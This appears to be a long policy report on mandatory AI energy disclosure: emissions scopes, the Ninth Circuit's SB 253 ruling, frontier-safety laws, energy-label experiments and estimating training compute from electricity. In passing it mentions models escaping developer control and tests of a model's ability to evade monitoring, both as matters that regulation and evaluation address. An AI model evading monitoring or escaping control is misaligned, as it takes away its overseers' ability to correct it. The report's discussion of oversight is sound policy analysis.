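Even a full report may cover very little of a developer's footprint. SB 253 uses the usual three scopes. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) defines Scope 1 by who owns or controls the source and Scope 2 by who buys the electricity.

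Suppose a developer's offices use 5 GWh of electricity a year, its models run on rented machines that use 2,000 GWh, and the grid emits 0.4 kg of CO2 per kilowatt-hour.

1. The developer pays the offices' electricity bill. Their 2,000 tonnes belong in its Scope 2.
2. The cloud company pays the data centre's electricity bill. The 800,000 tonnes from the rented machines belong in the cloud company's Scope 2.
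3. The developer has bought a computing service. It owns neither the power station nor the machines, and it has not bought the electricity, so it can place the same 800,000 tonnes in Scope 3.
4. SB 253 currently requires only Scopes 1 and 2. The developer reports 2,000 of its 802,000 tonnes, or 0.25 percent.

If the developer then moved half the work into its own data centre on the same grid, its reported emissions would rise 201-fold, from 2,000 to 402,000 tonnes, even though the actual emissions had not changed. Moving the work back would produce an equally large cut in reported emissions.

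The contract matters as much as the ownership of the building:

| Arrangement | Likely place in the developer's accounts |
|---|---|
| It owns the data centre and the gas turbines that power it | Scope 1 |
| It owns the data centre and buys grid electricity | Scope 2 |
| It owns the chips, rents the space and pays a metered electricity bill | Probably Scope 2 |
| It rents the machines by the hour | Scope 3 |
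| It reserves a whole site for years and decides what every chip does | Arguable |

The last case could matter most for frontier developers. The Greenhouse Gas Protocol lets companies set their reporting boundaries by financial control, operational control or share of ownership. A developer that reserves an entire site might conclude either that it controls the machines or that it is buying a service. Two developers with identical contracts could therefore report very different emissions totals.

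The emissions still appear in California's reports because Amazon, Google and Microsoft also exceed the revenue threshold and report the electricity they buy. But each company's report combines the emissions from all its customers, so readers can't tell how much comes from Claude or ChatGPT.

### The Ninth Circuit's ruling

From 2027, Scope 3 reporting would have required developers to include emissions from rented computing in their own reports. On 9 November 2026, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, found that requirement likely unconstitutional in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*. Business associations had challenged both SB 253 and SB 261, a companion law on climate-related financial risk.

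The associations argue that both laws force companies to speak, and the First Amendment restricts compelled speech as well as censorship. For commercial speech, courts apply a more lenient test called intermediate scrutiny, under which the law must directly advance a substantial state interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. Other compelled speech usually faces strict scrutiny, which requires the law to be narrowly tailored to a compelling state interest, and few laws survive it.

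Judge Jacqueline Nguyen's majority opinion treated Scope 1 and 2 reports as commercial speech because they contain facts about a company's own operations and bear on investors' decisions. In a passage quoted in WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026), the court compared the reports to "product warnings in capital markets", since high emissions may signal a risk to returns. It also noted that companies did not have to accept blame or endorse the state's climate policy.

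The requirement then passed intermediate scrutiny. The court accepted that California had substantial interests in giving investors accurate information and in reducing emissions. It credited studies that found emissions fell by about 7 to 8 percent under mandatory Scope 1 and 2 reporting. It rejected the argument that California should have limited the law to publicly traded companies or estimated the emissions itself. The court did not accept a third interest, preventing misleading speech, because the record did not show that companies that talk about climate change routinely mislead people.

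The court held that Scope 3 disclosures are not commercial speech, and are therefore subject to strict scrutiny, because the emissions concern "diffuse third-party conduct in the value chain" and are too loosely connected to the company's own operations and capital transactions.

Morrison Foerster explains that a company would have to collect Scope 3 figures from suppliers and contractors, or estimate them from industry averages and other proxies. The court thought neither method was accurate enough to justify compulsory reporting when California could encourage voluntary reports or produce its own estimates. It also found the link between Scope 3 emissions and investors' decisions too remote, and California had offered no evidence that Scope 3 reporting reduces emissions.

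The availability of state-made estimates did not defeat Scope 1 and 2 reporting but helped defeat Scope 3 reporting, because the court applied different levels of scrutiny. The outcome therefore depended mostly on whether the court classified the speech as commercial.

The ruling is preliminary. It decides which claims are likely to succeed and leaves the merits to the district court. Judge Mark Bennett dissented in part. WilmerHale expected a request for the full court to rehear the case and thought Supreme Court review was possible.

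A more immediate risk is that California could lose even the partial reports it now has. The district court has to decide whether the rest of SB 253 can stand without Scope 3 (severability). If it finds that the parts are inseparable, it could block Scope 1 and 2 reporting too.

### Applying the reasoning to a model-level rule

No American court has ruled on a law that requires energy figures for individual AI models. The analysis below is this report's own reading of how the Ninth Circuit's reasoning might apply to such a law. The Ninth Circuit's ruling binds only federal courts in the western states, so federal judges reviewing a New York law would not have to follow it.

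The reasoning on Scope 1 and 2 emissions would probably apply to a developer that runs its models in its own data centre. The energy used in a training run or a benchmark test is a fact about the developer's own operations, and reporting it in megawatt-hours takes no position on climate policy.

The court relied on investors for the link to a transaction, whereas most supporters of model-level reporting have the model's buyers in mind. That difference probably helps the state. A figure for energy per task describes the product on sale, much as an efficiency label describes a refrigerator, and courts have long treated product information as commercial speech. But the state's evidence would be weaker, because the studies behind the 7 to 8 percent figure measured the effect of company reports, and model-level figures may not have the same effect. The state would do better to rely mainly on buyers'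 need for information.

For rented computing, the ruling supports arguments on both sides. The cloud company holds the meter readings, and the court distrusted figures that a company has to obtain from others or estimate. But the developer has a contract with a known supplier, chooses the program and decides how long it runs, so the relationship is not much like a diffuse value chain. A court could reasonably regard a training run on rented chips as the developer's own operation, even though carbon accountants put it in Scope 3.

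Lawmakers could avoid much of this uncertainty by splitting the reporting duty between the developer and the cloud company. The developer would report how many hours it used each type of chip, based on its logs and invoices. The cloud company would use its meters to report the average electricity per chip-hour at each site, including cooling. Each would disclose facts about its own conduct, and readers could multiply the two figures to estimate electricity use.

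| What the law would require | Developer owns the data centre | Developer rents the machines |
|---|---|---|
| Metered electricity | Probably intermediate scrutiny | Uncertain |
| Chip-hours by type of chip | Probably intermediate scrutiny | Probably intermediate scrutiny |
| Emissions from making the chips | Resembles Scope 3 | Resembles Scope 3 |
| An essay on whether the model's benefits justify its footprint | Probably strict scrutiny | Probably strict scrutiny |

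The last row follows from the part of the ruling on SB 261. The court objected to that law because it makes companies predict uncertain events and express value-laden judgments on a contested subject. A star rating would fall between the megawatt-hours and the essay. A rating calculated directly from a measurement would resemble an appliance label, but a compulsory declaration that a model is "not green" would invite a legal challenge.

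The same rules might also conflict with trade-secret law. In 2002 another federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that could have led to publication of cigarette ingredients, holding that the state would be taking the manufacturers' property without compensation. Developers could make a similar argument against disclosing figures for a recent training run, but their case would be much weaker for energy per task.

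xAI has asked the Ninth Circuit to block a California law that makes AI companies disclose what their training data contains, after a district court refused to do so. In its appeal brief, the state defends the law as serving "an important governmental interest" in transparency, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. The law covers facts about individual models that developers hold and publish for customers, so the Ninth Circuit's decision may be a better guide to a model-level energy rule than the ruling on SB 253.

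### Frontier-safety laws and documents at release

A state that wanted energy figures on release day could add them to a report that developers already have to publish. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires this report when developers release a new frontier model. It covers basic facts such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarise their catastrophic risk assessments, give the results and describe the role of outside evaluators.

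The Act doesn't require any environmental figures. Its definition of catastrophic risk doesn't indirectly require them either, because it covers events such as a model helping to make a biological weapon, carrying out a serious cyberattack or escaping its developer's control. The electricity a model uses in ordinary service doesn't qualify, however large the amount. A company can therefore comply fully with a card that has no section on energy.

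New York's RAISE Act, which lawmakers revised to follow California's law closely, also covers safety frameworks and the reporting of serious incidents. It requires nothing on energy, water or emissions.

An energy item would be easy to draft into SB 53, but the Act lets developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, as long as they describe what kind of information they removed and why. Without a limit on that exception, a developer could redact the energy used by its training run and still comply. Energy per benchmark question would be a better item to require, since it is harder to defend as a trade secret.

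The law's coverage would also need attention, because SB 53 defines frontier models by the computation used in training. That measure was chosen as a sign of dangerous abilities, but a smaller model with hundreds of millions of users could consume much more electricity in service.

### Data-centre laws, Congress and South Korea

California enacted seven laws on data centres in September 2026. Laws of this kind bind the owner or operator of a data centre, so they don't cover a developer that rents machines in one unless they also name tenants. They are easier to defend constitutionally because a data centre's electricity and water use are facts about the operator's own operations, so a duty to report them is similar to the Scope 1 and 2 requirements that the Ninth Circuit allowed.

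Environmental reporting has met resistance even in California, where Governor Newsom vetoed a bill in October 2025 that would have made data centres report their water use. He said he was reluctant to impose rigid reporting rules on the sector without understanding their effect on businesses and customers.

Congress has not passed a law requiring disclosure of energy figures for AI models. The Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act, which Senator Edward Markey introduced in 2024, would have ordered a federal study and set up a voluntary reporting system, but it expired at the end of that Congress. The Clean Cloud Act, which Senator Sheldon Whitehouse introduced in 2025, would go further by collecting electricity data from data centres and charging them for emissions above a declining limit. It has not passed either. The Energy Information Administration's proposed survey of data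 centres is closer to taking effect because it relies on powers the agency already has.

Federal policy could also limit what states do. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing officials to challenge state AI laws and to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state standards. The order also called for legislation to pre-empt state AI laws, but exempted those on data-centre infrastructure, apart from general permitting reforms. A state would therefore face more federal opposition if it required energy figures in system cards than if it required them from data centres.

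South Korea's approach is similar to California's and New York's. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to assess and manage safety risks, and companies to tell users when they are dealing with certain kinds of AI. The law promotes data centre construction but does not require developers to disclose how much energy their models use.

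## Whether disclosure changes what users, buyers and companies do

A law that makes developers publish energy figures saves energy only if somebody acts on them. Users might switch to models that use less energy, corporate customers might add energy requirements to their contracts, or developers might reduce their energy use to avoid publishing an embarrassing figure. Researchers have run experiments on users but have hardly studied corporate customers. There is better evidence on how companies that disclose respond, but it comes from factories and power stations.

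### An energy grade for chatbots

*Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?* (Klesel and Messer, 2026) reports the best test so far of an energy label for AI. Klesel and Messer analysed answers from 365 British adults recruited through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. Each participant chose between two versions of a fictional chatbot, one rated five stars out of five for performance and the other three, and then used the version they had chosen.

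In addition to the stars, 173 randomly selected participants saw an energy grade from A to G, modeled on the European appliance label. The five-star model had an F and the three-star model had a B. The other 192 participants saw only the stars.

The share choosing the lean, three-star model rose about eightfold, from 4.7 percent without the grade to 39.3 percent with it. The odds of choosing it (the number who chose it divided by the number who didn't) were 12.89 times as high with the grade, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 6.1 to 27.2. The paper reports a chi-square statistic of 269.63, but its counts give about 65, which is still far too large to attribute to chance.

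The grade had a stronger effect on people with stronger environmental attitudes. Among people who saw only stars, attitudes made no detectable difference, presumably because these people had no energy information to act on.

Both versions secretly ran the same model, GPT-4o mini, but people who chose the lean version gave it lower ratings. Median satisfaction was 5.33 for the lean version and 6.00 for the five-star version, and median quality ratings were 5.00 and 5.33. Klesel and Messer call this a placebo effect, in which people who expect a weaker model experience one. That is plausible, but participants chose their own version, and people who pick the greener option may be harder to please. The lean version's three stars could also have lowered expectations, regardless of its energy grade.

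Klesel and Messer also checked for moral licensing, the tendency to behave worse after doing something good. People who chose the lean version sent a median of 4.5 prompts and the others sent 4, with prompts of similar length. Neither difference was statistically significant. But the tests had only a 5 to 12 percent chance of detecting effects of the size observed, so the results are weak evidence about whether licensing happens.

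If the lean model had used a fifth as much energy as the other, the grade would have cut average energy per person by about 29 percent. The cut would probably be smaller in a real service, because the experiment's task was short, nothing depended on the answer, and the grade was the only difference between the two groups' screens. Klesel and Messer also expect a smaller effect in everyday use.

### When the lean model is slower or weaker

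People are less willing to choose an energy-saving model when it answers more slowly. Kim, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Slow Down*, gave 89 American computer-science students a working chatbot with five "eco modes", which saved energy partly by processing more requests together and so answered more slowly. Students preferred the mildest mode to the normal one about 45 percent of the time, but preferred the slowest, which took about ten times as long to write each token, less than 5 percent of the time.

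Students with strong environmental values were more likely to choose the mildest mode, but like the other students, they gave up on the slow modes. About 65 percent of all students said they were unlikely to use such a system regularly.

The savings shown to the students were also much larger than a commercial chatbot could offer. Kim and colleagues estimate that the mildest mode saved 12 grams of carbon dioxide per query, or 14.6 kg a year for someone who sends 1,217 queries. Masley estimates that a query causes 0.28 grams in total, so even a mode that eliminated all of it would save the same person only 0.34 kg a year. Part of the gap arises because the simulated normal mode handled one request at a time, while a busy service handles many together.

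A letter grade avoids this problem by showing only which model is better. This makes it persuasive but also hides how little a user saves on an ordinary chat answer. Labels would be easier to defend for coding agents and video, where one choice can save a noticeable amount of electricity.

In *From Perception to Action*, Patkar, Rani and colleagues (2026) surveyed 77 people, mostly from universities and technology jobs. An energy-efficient mode appealed to 69 percent, but only 39 percent said they would choose one if it performed worse.

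In one study, 11 people spent five days using a chatbot that had three modes and showed running estimates of energy use. They sent 56 percent of their prompts to the leanest mode. The quarter they sent to the most powerful mode accounted for about 89 percent of the estimated energy. Three heavy users accounted for 77 percent of the total.

Patkar and colleagues calculate that the group used 47 percent less energy than it would have by sending everything to the most powerful mode. But the study had no control group, and people with three modes to choose from would probably have used the lighter ones sometimes even without energy information.

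*GPTFootprint* (2025) describes a browser extension that showed nine ChatGPT users their running environmental impact for a week. The users reacted strongly to the figures but often didn't change their behavior, because they found ChatGPT too useful.

### What appliance labels suggest

European shops have displayed energy labels on appliances since the 1990s. The research that Klesel and Messer review suggests that labels help people find efficient appliances, though the effect on behaviour can be modest. One study they cite, an online experiment by the economists Lucas Davis and Gilbert Metcalf, tested American labels that gave energy costs for the buyer's own state instead of the national average. People in high-cost states chose more efficient appliances and people in low-cost states chose less efficient ones. Overall spending on efficiency hardly changed.

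Klesel and Messer also mention that reports comparing a household's energy use with its neighbours' typically reduce consumption by 2 percent. That figure is probably a better guide to a label's lasting effect on AI use than one choice in a ten-minute experiment, because it measures energy use over time.

An energy label influences the choice of an AI model less than the choice of a refrigerator. An efficient refrigerator keeps food just as cold, but an efficient model may give a worse answer. The refrigerator's owner also pays for its electricity, while someone with a flat monthly subscription saves nothing by choosing the efficient model. However, users can change models with one click, which makes a label easier to act on.

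Klesel and Messer suggest that a service could make the lean model the default, or send each question to the smallest model that can handle it. Either would probably save more than a label would, since most people never change a setting. A provider could do both without publishing anything, so neither is a strong argument for disclosure.

### Corporate buyers

A company that picks a model for 50,000 employees can ask for information that an individual can't. Trellis' *Sustainable AI tools, frameworks and best practices*, a running list for sustainability staff, shows that some companies began asking in 2026. GitLab, which makes programming tools, adopted guidelines on what AI suppliers should disclose in contracts. The Business Council on Climate Change published sample questions and contract wording. Okta, a software firm, encourages employees to use the models that need the least energy.

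Salesforce now publishes energy and emissions figures in the fact sheets for its own models. Etsy uses a tool that estimates the footprint of closed models from data on open ones. Such estimates can't account for improvements that outsiders don't know about, so developers get no credit for them and buyers have good reason to want the real figures.

No study has measured whether these requests change what developers do. Buyers have little financial incentive to choose a model with lower emissions. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* describes a hypothetical finance company that spends $100,000 a year on AI and causes perhaps 5.4 tonnes of emissions. Even if the company valued avoiding each tonne at $100, avoiding all of them would be worth only $540, far too little to outweigh a difference in quality between two models.

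Buyers are therefore more likely to obtain figures than to switch models because of them. A supplier might also share the figures only under a confidentiality agreement. A contract can shift emissions between customers without reducing them. The same paper recommends choosing a cleaner region, since the carbon intensity of American grid regions varies more than fivefold. But if a developer serves one customer from the cleaner region and moves another customer's work to a dirtier one, only the first customer's reported emissions fall.

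### Mandatory reporting by factories and power stations

Most studies of emissions-reporting mandates use a method called difference-in-differences. They measure how emissions changed at firms that had to report, then subtract the change at similar firms that didn't. If emissions fell by 10 percent in the first group and 2 percent in the second, the estimated effect of the rule is a reduction of 8 percentage points. This estimate is valid only if emissions in both groups would have changed at the same rate without the rule.

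Since 2013, companies incorporated in the UK and listed on a major stock exchange have had to state their Scope 1 and 2 emissions in their annual reports. *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) compares 24 of these companies with about 100 listed companies elsewhere in western Europe from 2009 to 2018, using the independently verified emissions of each factory in the EU's carbon market. The British companies' emissions fell by about 8 percent relative to the others', and their gross margins did not change significantly.

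This is surprising, because each factory's emissions were already public. The rule only required companies to add them up and put the total in their annual reports. Downar and colleagues think publishing the total shamed companies into making cuts. However, they measured only direct emissions in Europe, so a company that shut its own generator and bought electricity instead would appear to have cut its emissions. They also couldn't rule out that some companies moved production outside Europe.

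Jouvenot and Krueger (2019), in *Mandatory Corporate Carbon Disclosure*, estimate the effect of the same rule at about 16 percent, but they relied on companies' voluntary figures and outside estimates, which are less reliable than verified data. Harvey (2025), in *US companies routinely underestimate their emissions*, reports that large American companies often revise their published emissions, usually upwards.

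Since 2010, the United States has required most large emitters to report each facility's emissions, usually if they exceed 25,000 tonnes a year. For the first two years, only the Environmental Protection Agency could see the data. *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking* (Tomar, 2023) found that emissions fell by 7.9 percent relative to Canadian facilities after the agency published the data, but found no significant fall before then. The finding for the confidential period is less certain because Tomar had to estimate emissions from before 2010. If it holds for AI, the confidential energy records that the EU requires will not reduce energy use by themselves.

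Tomar concludes that managers used the data to compare their facilities with competitors'. Emissions per unit of activity became more alike within industries, and facilities cut emissions more where senators favoured climate laws. He found no strong evidence of pressure from investors, customers or the general public. This counts against expecting disclosure to work through public pressure, but gives some support to the view that rival engineers would study each other's figures.

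The effect on power stations was less straightforward. According to NBER's *Emissions Disclosure Requirements Lower CO₂ Output* (2021), emission rates fell by 7 percent at plants above the reporting threshold but rose by 25 to 56 percent at small exempt plants with the same owners. If a company's exempt plants produce 20 of every 100 tonnes it emits, a 25 percent rise there adds 5 tonnes, nearly cancelling the 5.6 tonnes saved by a 7 percent cut at its other plants. In the later journal version of this research, Yang, Muller and Liang found no reduction when they looked at whole companies.

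| Study | Rule | Effect on reported emissions | Limits or signs of shifting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downar and colleagues | UK listed companies | Down about 8% | Shift outside Europe possible |
| Jouvenot and Krueger | UK listed companies | Down about 16% | Relies on voluntary figures and estimates |
| Tomar | US large facilities | Down 7.9% | No sign of work moving abroad |
| Yang and colleagues | US power stations | Emission rate down 7% | No reduction for the company as a whole |

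Bauckloh, Klein and colleagues found similarly mixed results for the American programme. Companies covered by it reduced their carbon intensity more than unaffected companies did, but not their total emissions. A theoretical paper, *Measuring Greenhouse Gas Emissions*, supports mandatory reporting of Scopes 1 and 3 but predicts that it would also shift emissions elsewhere.

The Ninth Circuit accepted evidence that disclosure cuts emissions by 7 to 8 percent when it let California's Scope 1 and 2 reporting go ahead. It found that the state had not shown such a link for Scope 3. The 7 to 8 percent range fairly summarizes the studies of individual plants and of the British rule, but the power-station result makes it less certain for whole companies.

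The American programme may end before it can be studied further, because in 2025 the Trump administration announced a plan to repeal it. *Inside the struggle to dismantle America's greenhouse gas data* (2026) reports that many oil and gas companies asked the government to keep the programme, while also lobbying to weaken its rules on methane.

### How far these results apply to AI

AI developers can shift work to avoid a reporting threshold more easily than factories can, because they can send it to rented machines or move computation from a final training run into experiments that the rule doesn't cover. A company total that included rented machines and experiments would count both. But Tomar's results suggest that competitors need detailed figures to compare themselves with, so a good rule would require figures for individual models that add up to that total.

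An 8 percent cut would also matter less in an industry growing as fast as AI. Electricity use at AI-focused data centres rose by 50 percent in 2025. At that rate, growth would cancel an 8 percent cut in about two and a half months.

### Cheaper answers and total use

Disclosure might make AI more efficient without reducing its total energy use, because people may use AI more if each answer costs less. Economists call this the rebound effect, or the Jevons paradox when it is large enough to raise total energy use.

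Google's figures show that AI use can grow as fast as efficiency. The energy used by its median Gemini text prompt fell 33-fold in a year. Over roughly the same period, the number of tokens the company processed each month rose about 50-fold, from 9.7 trillion to more than 480 trillion, according to its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. These figures can't simply be multiplied to find the change in total energy use, because the tokens cover all of Google's products and the median covers only text prompts in Gemini.

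These figures don't show how much of the growth came from greater efficiency. Models also improved that year, and Google was adding AI summaries to searches by people who hadn't asked for them. Cheaper computing presumably helped make those summaries affordable, so some of the growth was probably a rebound. Measuring that rebound would require knowing how many tokens Google would have processed if its models had stayed as costly to run.

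Users who switch to a leaner model could offset some of the energy saving by repeating questions it answers badly. Patkar and colleagues raise this possibility, but their estimates suggest it would rarely cancel the saving. For a 100-token question and a 500-token answer, they estimate that the leanest mode uses 0.029 Wh and the most powerful one 0.456 Wh, so a user would have to ask the leanest mode about 16 times to use as much energy as asking the most powerful one once.

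The shortage of chips is a more serious problem. When a user picks a smaller model, the provider gives the chips that would have run the larger one to another customer or to its researchers. As long as demand exceeds capacity, such choices let a company do more with the same electricity but barely reduce its consumption. They could still save energy later if they lead the company to build fewer data centres.

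All this weakens the case for relying on efficiency to curb AI's energy use and for disclosing only energy per answer, but not the case for publishing total energy use, which would reveal a rebound.

### A trial that would settle more

A large AI provider could test the effect on users within a year. It would randomly assign accounts to three groups for six months. The first would see the usual menu of models, and the second would see the same menu with an energy grade and an estimate in watt-hours. The third would get a lower-energy model by default, with no energy information, to show how labelling compares with changing the default. Business customers would enter the trial as whole organisations, because colleagues talk to each other.

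The main result should be the total energy used by each account, including repeated questions and agents' work, since the share of people who choose the lean model can rise while energy use stays the same. The provider should also record how many tasks users finish and how many cancel, because some may move to a competitor. The trial would have to be large because a few heavy users account for so much of the energy. A standard approximation is:

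> accounts per group = 16 × (standard deviation ÷ difference to detect)²

If the standard deviation is five times the mean, detecting a 2 percent change takes about a million accounts in each group. A company with hundreds of millions of users could easily run a test that large, but a university could not.

There are too few frontier developers for a randomised test of how they respond to disclosure. A regulator could instead test data centres, publishing energy and water figures for a random half of them a year before the rest. The European Commission already collects such figures, but it would have to drop its confidentiality rule before publishing them. Researchers would then compare the two halves, and check each operator's total to see whether it had moved work to sites whose figures were still secret.

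## What energy reports would tell regulators about computing power

Energy figures could also help regulators check how much computing power went into training a model. The EU and California use the number of arithmetic operations in training to decide which AI models need extra safety measures. Developers seldom publish that number, but anyone who knows how much electricity a training run used can estimate it. The estimate is accurate enough to catch a large misstatement, but usually too rough to settle which side of a legal threshold a model falls on.

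### Why the law counts operations

Compute governance means overseeing AI through the computing power used to build and run it. Regulators care more about what a model can do than how much computing power it uses, but they can't test a model before it exists, and test results depend on how hard the testers try. But a developer can calculate the number of operations before training. According to a passage in the EU AI Act cited by the law firm Pinsent Masons, developers should know in advance that they will cross the Act's computing threshold, because large training runs require them to allocate computing power early.

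The Act presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. That was still the rule in July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the threshold is meant to capture the most advanced models. A developer whose model reaches it must notify the EU's AI Office within two weeks, but may argue that the model is an exception. A lower threshold of 10²³ operations helps determine whether a model counts as general-purpose.

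California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in later tuning. National Law Review notes that its most demanding requirements apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

Both thresholds may change. The European Commission has to amend the European threshold when better algorithms or chips make it outdated, and its *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act* describes the threshold as "currently under review". California's Department of Technology reviews the state's definitions every year. Under the statute, reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, it must aim for definitions "verifiable by parties other than the frontier developer". Outsiders can't verify the operation count of a closed model today, so a public energy figure seems an obvious remedy.

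### From electricity back to operations

The earlier training example converted 10²⁶ operations into 97 GWh of electricity. The same formula works in reverse:

> operations = (energy ÷ power per chip) × 3,600 × achieved operations per second per chip

The number of operations a given amount of energy can support depends on the chip and the precision of its arithmetic. An H100 can do about twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with the finer 16-bit ones, for roughly the same power. Nvidia rates the H100's successor, the B200, at about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in 16-bit and twice that in 8-bit, with a power limit of 1 kW. Doubling the 1 kW to cover servers and cooling, as the example did for the H100, gives 2 kW per chip, so 97 GWh would power 48.5 million chip-hours. At 40 percent utilisation in 8-bit, that amounts to 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations.

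| Chip and number format | Utilisation | Operations from 97 GWh |
|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 15% | 3.7 × 10²⁵ |
| H100, 16-bit | 40% | 1.0 × 10²⁶ |
| B200, 16-bit | 40% | 1.6 × 10²⁶ |
| H100, 8-bit | 40% | 2.0 × 10²⁶ |
| B200, 8-bit | 40% | 3.1 × 10²⁶ |

The same amount of electricity could therefore represent anything from about a third of California's threshold to three times it. At the energy per operation that Morrison and colleagues measured, the run would have taken 7.8 × 10²⁵ operations, just under the threshold. Newer chips will widen the range. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on backslashN's LessWrong post, puts the 8-bit speed of Nvidia's Rubin chip at 4.4 times its 16-bit speed, rather than the usual two times. If Rubin is about as efficient as the B200 in 16-bit, 97 GWh could represent around 7 × 10²⁶ operations.

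SB 53 counts "integer or floating-point operations" without mentioning precision, so a developer that switches to 8-bit arithmetic reaches the threshold with half the electricity. Nesov's estimates show how this can confuse outsiders. He had guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models took 3 × 10²⁶ operations in 8-bit, and now thinks they took fewer than 10²⁶, probably in 16-bit. On H100s at 40 percent utilisation, the old guess implies 147 GWh, while 10²⁶ operations in 16-bit implies 97 GWh. That is three times as many operations for only one and a half times the energy, so Nesov couldn't have used a published figure of 120 GWh to tell which guess was right.

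The method works when the hardware is ordinary. Wan and colleagues record that in 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed 6.0 × 10²³ operations and 570,000 to 760,000 kWh for its model. At the H100 example's rate, that much electricity implies 5.9 to 7.8 × 10²³ operations. AI21 may have calculated the energy from chip-hours instead of metering it, which weakens the check.

### Which side of the threshold

The table below converts each legal threshold into electricity. It uses the B200 in 8-bit at 40 percent utilisation for the low end and the H100 in 16-bit at 15 percent for the high end.

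| Threshold | Probably below it | Could be either side | Probably above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model (10²³) | Under 0.03 GWh | 0.03–0.26 GWh | Over 0.26 GWh |
| EU, systemic risk (10²⁵) | Under 3 GWh | 3–26 GWh | Over 26 GWh |
| California (10²⁶) | Under 31 GWh | 31–262 GWh | Over 262 GWh |

A training run that uses 97 GWh is clearly above the European systemic-risk threshold, and one that uses 1 GWh is clearly below it. The uncertain band is more than eight times as wide at the top as at the bottom, and it is widest in absolute terms around California's threshold, where the disputed models are likely to be. Nvidia's Rubin chips would reduce the lower limits further, and extensive reinforcement learning would raise the upper ones.

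Knowing the chip and the number format would narrow the range to a factor of about 2.7, the ratio between 40 and 15 percent utilisation. A developer that published all three could just as easily publish the number of operations.

The choice of what to count matters more. If the 97 GWh covered all development instead of one run, dividing by the spending multipliers from OpenAI, Z.ai and MiniMax would leave 9 to 22 GWh for the final run. Across the same chips and utilisation rates, that energy could power from 4 × 10²⁴ to 7 × 10²⁵ operations, a range that spans the European systemic-risk threshold. A regulator interested in thresholds needs the final run and its tuning listed separately.

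Regulators could learn even less from a carbon figure. The 97 GWh run would emit about 2,300 tonnes on hydroelectricity and 80,000 on coal, so a developer that published its emissions without identifying its grid would not reveal much about its computing.

European officials can already ask a provider for its operation count, so energy is more useful to them as a check on that number. Suppose a developer declares 9 × 10²⁵ operations on B200s at 8-bit precision. At 40 percent utilisation, the run should have used about 28 GWh. If the electricity records show 97 GWh, the developer may have undercounted, or its chips may have been idle much of the time. The mismatch gives the AI Office a reason to ask for the logs, though it doesn't prove that the declaration is false.

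### Capable models below California's threshold

Developers now need fewer operations to build a strong model, which is a larger problem for compute thresholds. Most of this year's Claude models took fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that Anthropic's Kaplan says advanced the frontier. He attributes most of the capability growth in recent years to better algorithms.

On the plain wording of SB 53, most of this year's Claude models aren't frontier models, so the law didn't require Anthropic to publish release reports for them. Anthropic publishes system cards anyway, but an energy requirement added to the law wouldn't have covered these models. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* describes the aim of the yearly review as keeping the law focused on developers "who are themselves at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". The law's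 threshold no longer does this well, because it misses most of Anthropic's models.

Some people oppose lowering the threshold. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, thinks a federal threshold of 10²⁵ would burden smaller developers because it is about one-hundredth of the 10²⁷ operations associated with leading models. By Kaplan's figure, most of the 2026 Claude models fall below 10²⁶ operations, and possibly below 10²⁵, so the gap is much smaller than Sacks suggests. His concern about small firms is reasonable, but a revenue test like California's would address it without raising the threshold.

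Any fixed compute threshold will become outdated. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* warns that the threshold can drift from the capability it was meant to capture, and cites a finding that algorithmic efficiency often doubles every 16 months. At that pace, the number of operations needed for a given level of capability falls tenfold in about four and a half years.

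A threshold in gigawatt-hours would become outdated even sooner, because chips improve too. If chip efficiency also rises by 40 percent a year, as Epoch AI estimates, the electricity needed for the same ability falls by more than half each year. A model that took 97 GWh would take about 7 GWh three years later. Energy is therefore a poor sign of what a model can do, especially when comparing models from different years.

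OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before later tuning. Better algorithms lower the loss, so a limit on it would catch an efficient model that a limit on operations would miss. But pretraining loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the source of many recent gains. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* uses Kaplan's data to show that three successive Claude Sonnet models, 3.5 to 3.7, had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. The scores came from different test settings, so small differences mean little. Kaplan warns that limiting only pretraining could also push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own safety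 risks.

Anthropic would rather combine tests of the finished model, tests of its ability to evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI contributes to building the next model. These are closer to what regulators worry about, but they take far more work than counting operations, and most can't be done before training. An operation count still makes sense as a first filter for choosing which developers get that scrutiny.

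Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives one reason it may stay important: many improved algorithms help little in small runs and much more in large ones. In his invented example, a new design saves about 10 percent in a small run but makes a run of 10²⁵ operations four times as efficient, so a developer with few chips would gain little from copying it.

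### Checking an agreed slowdown

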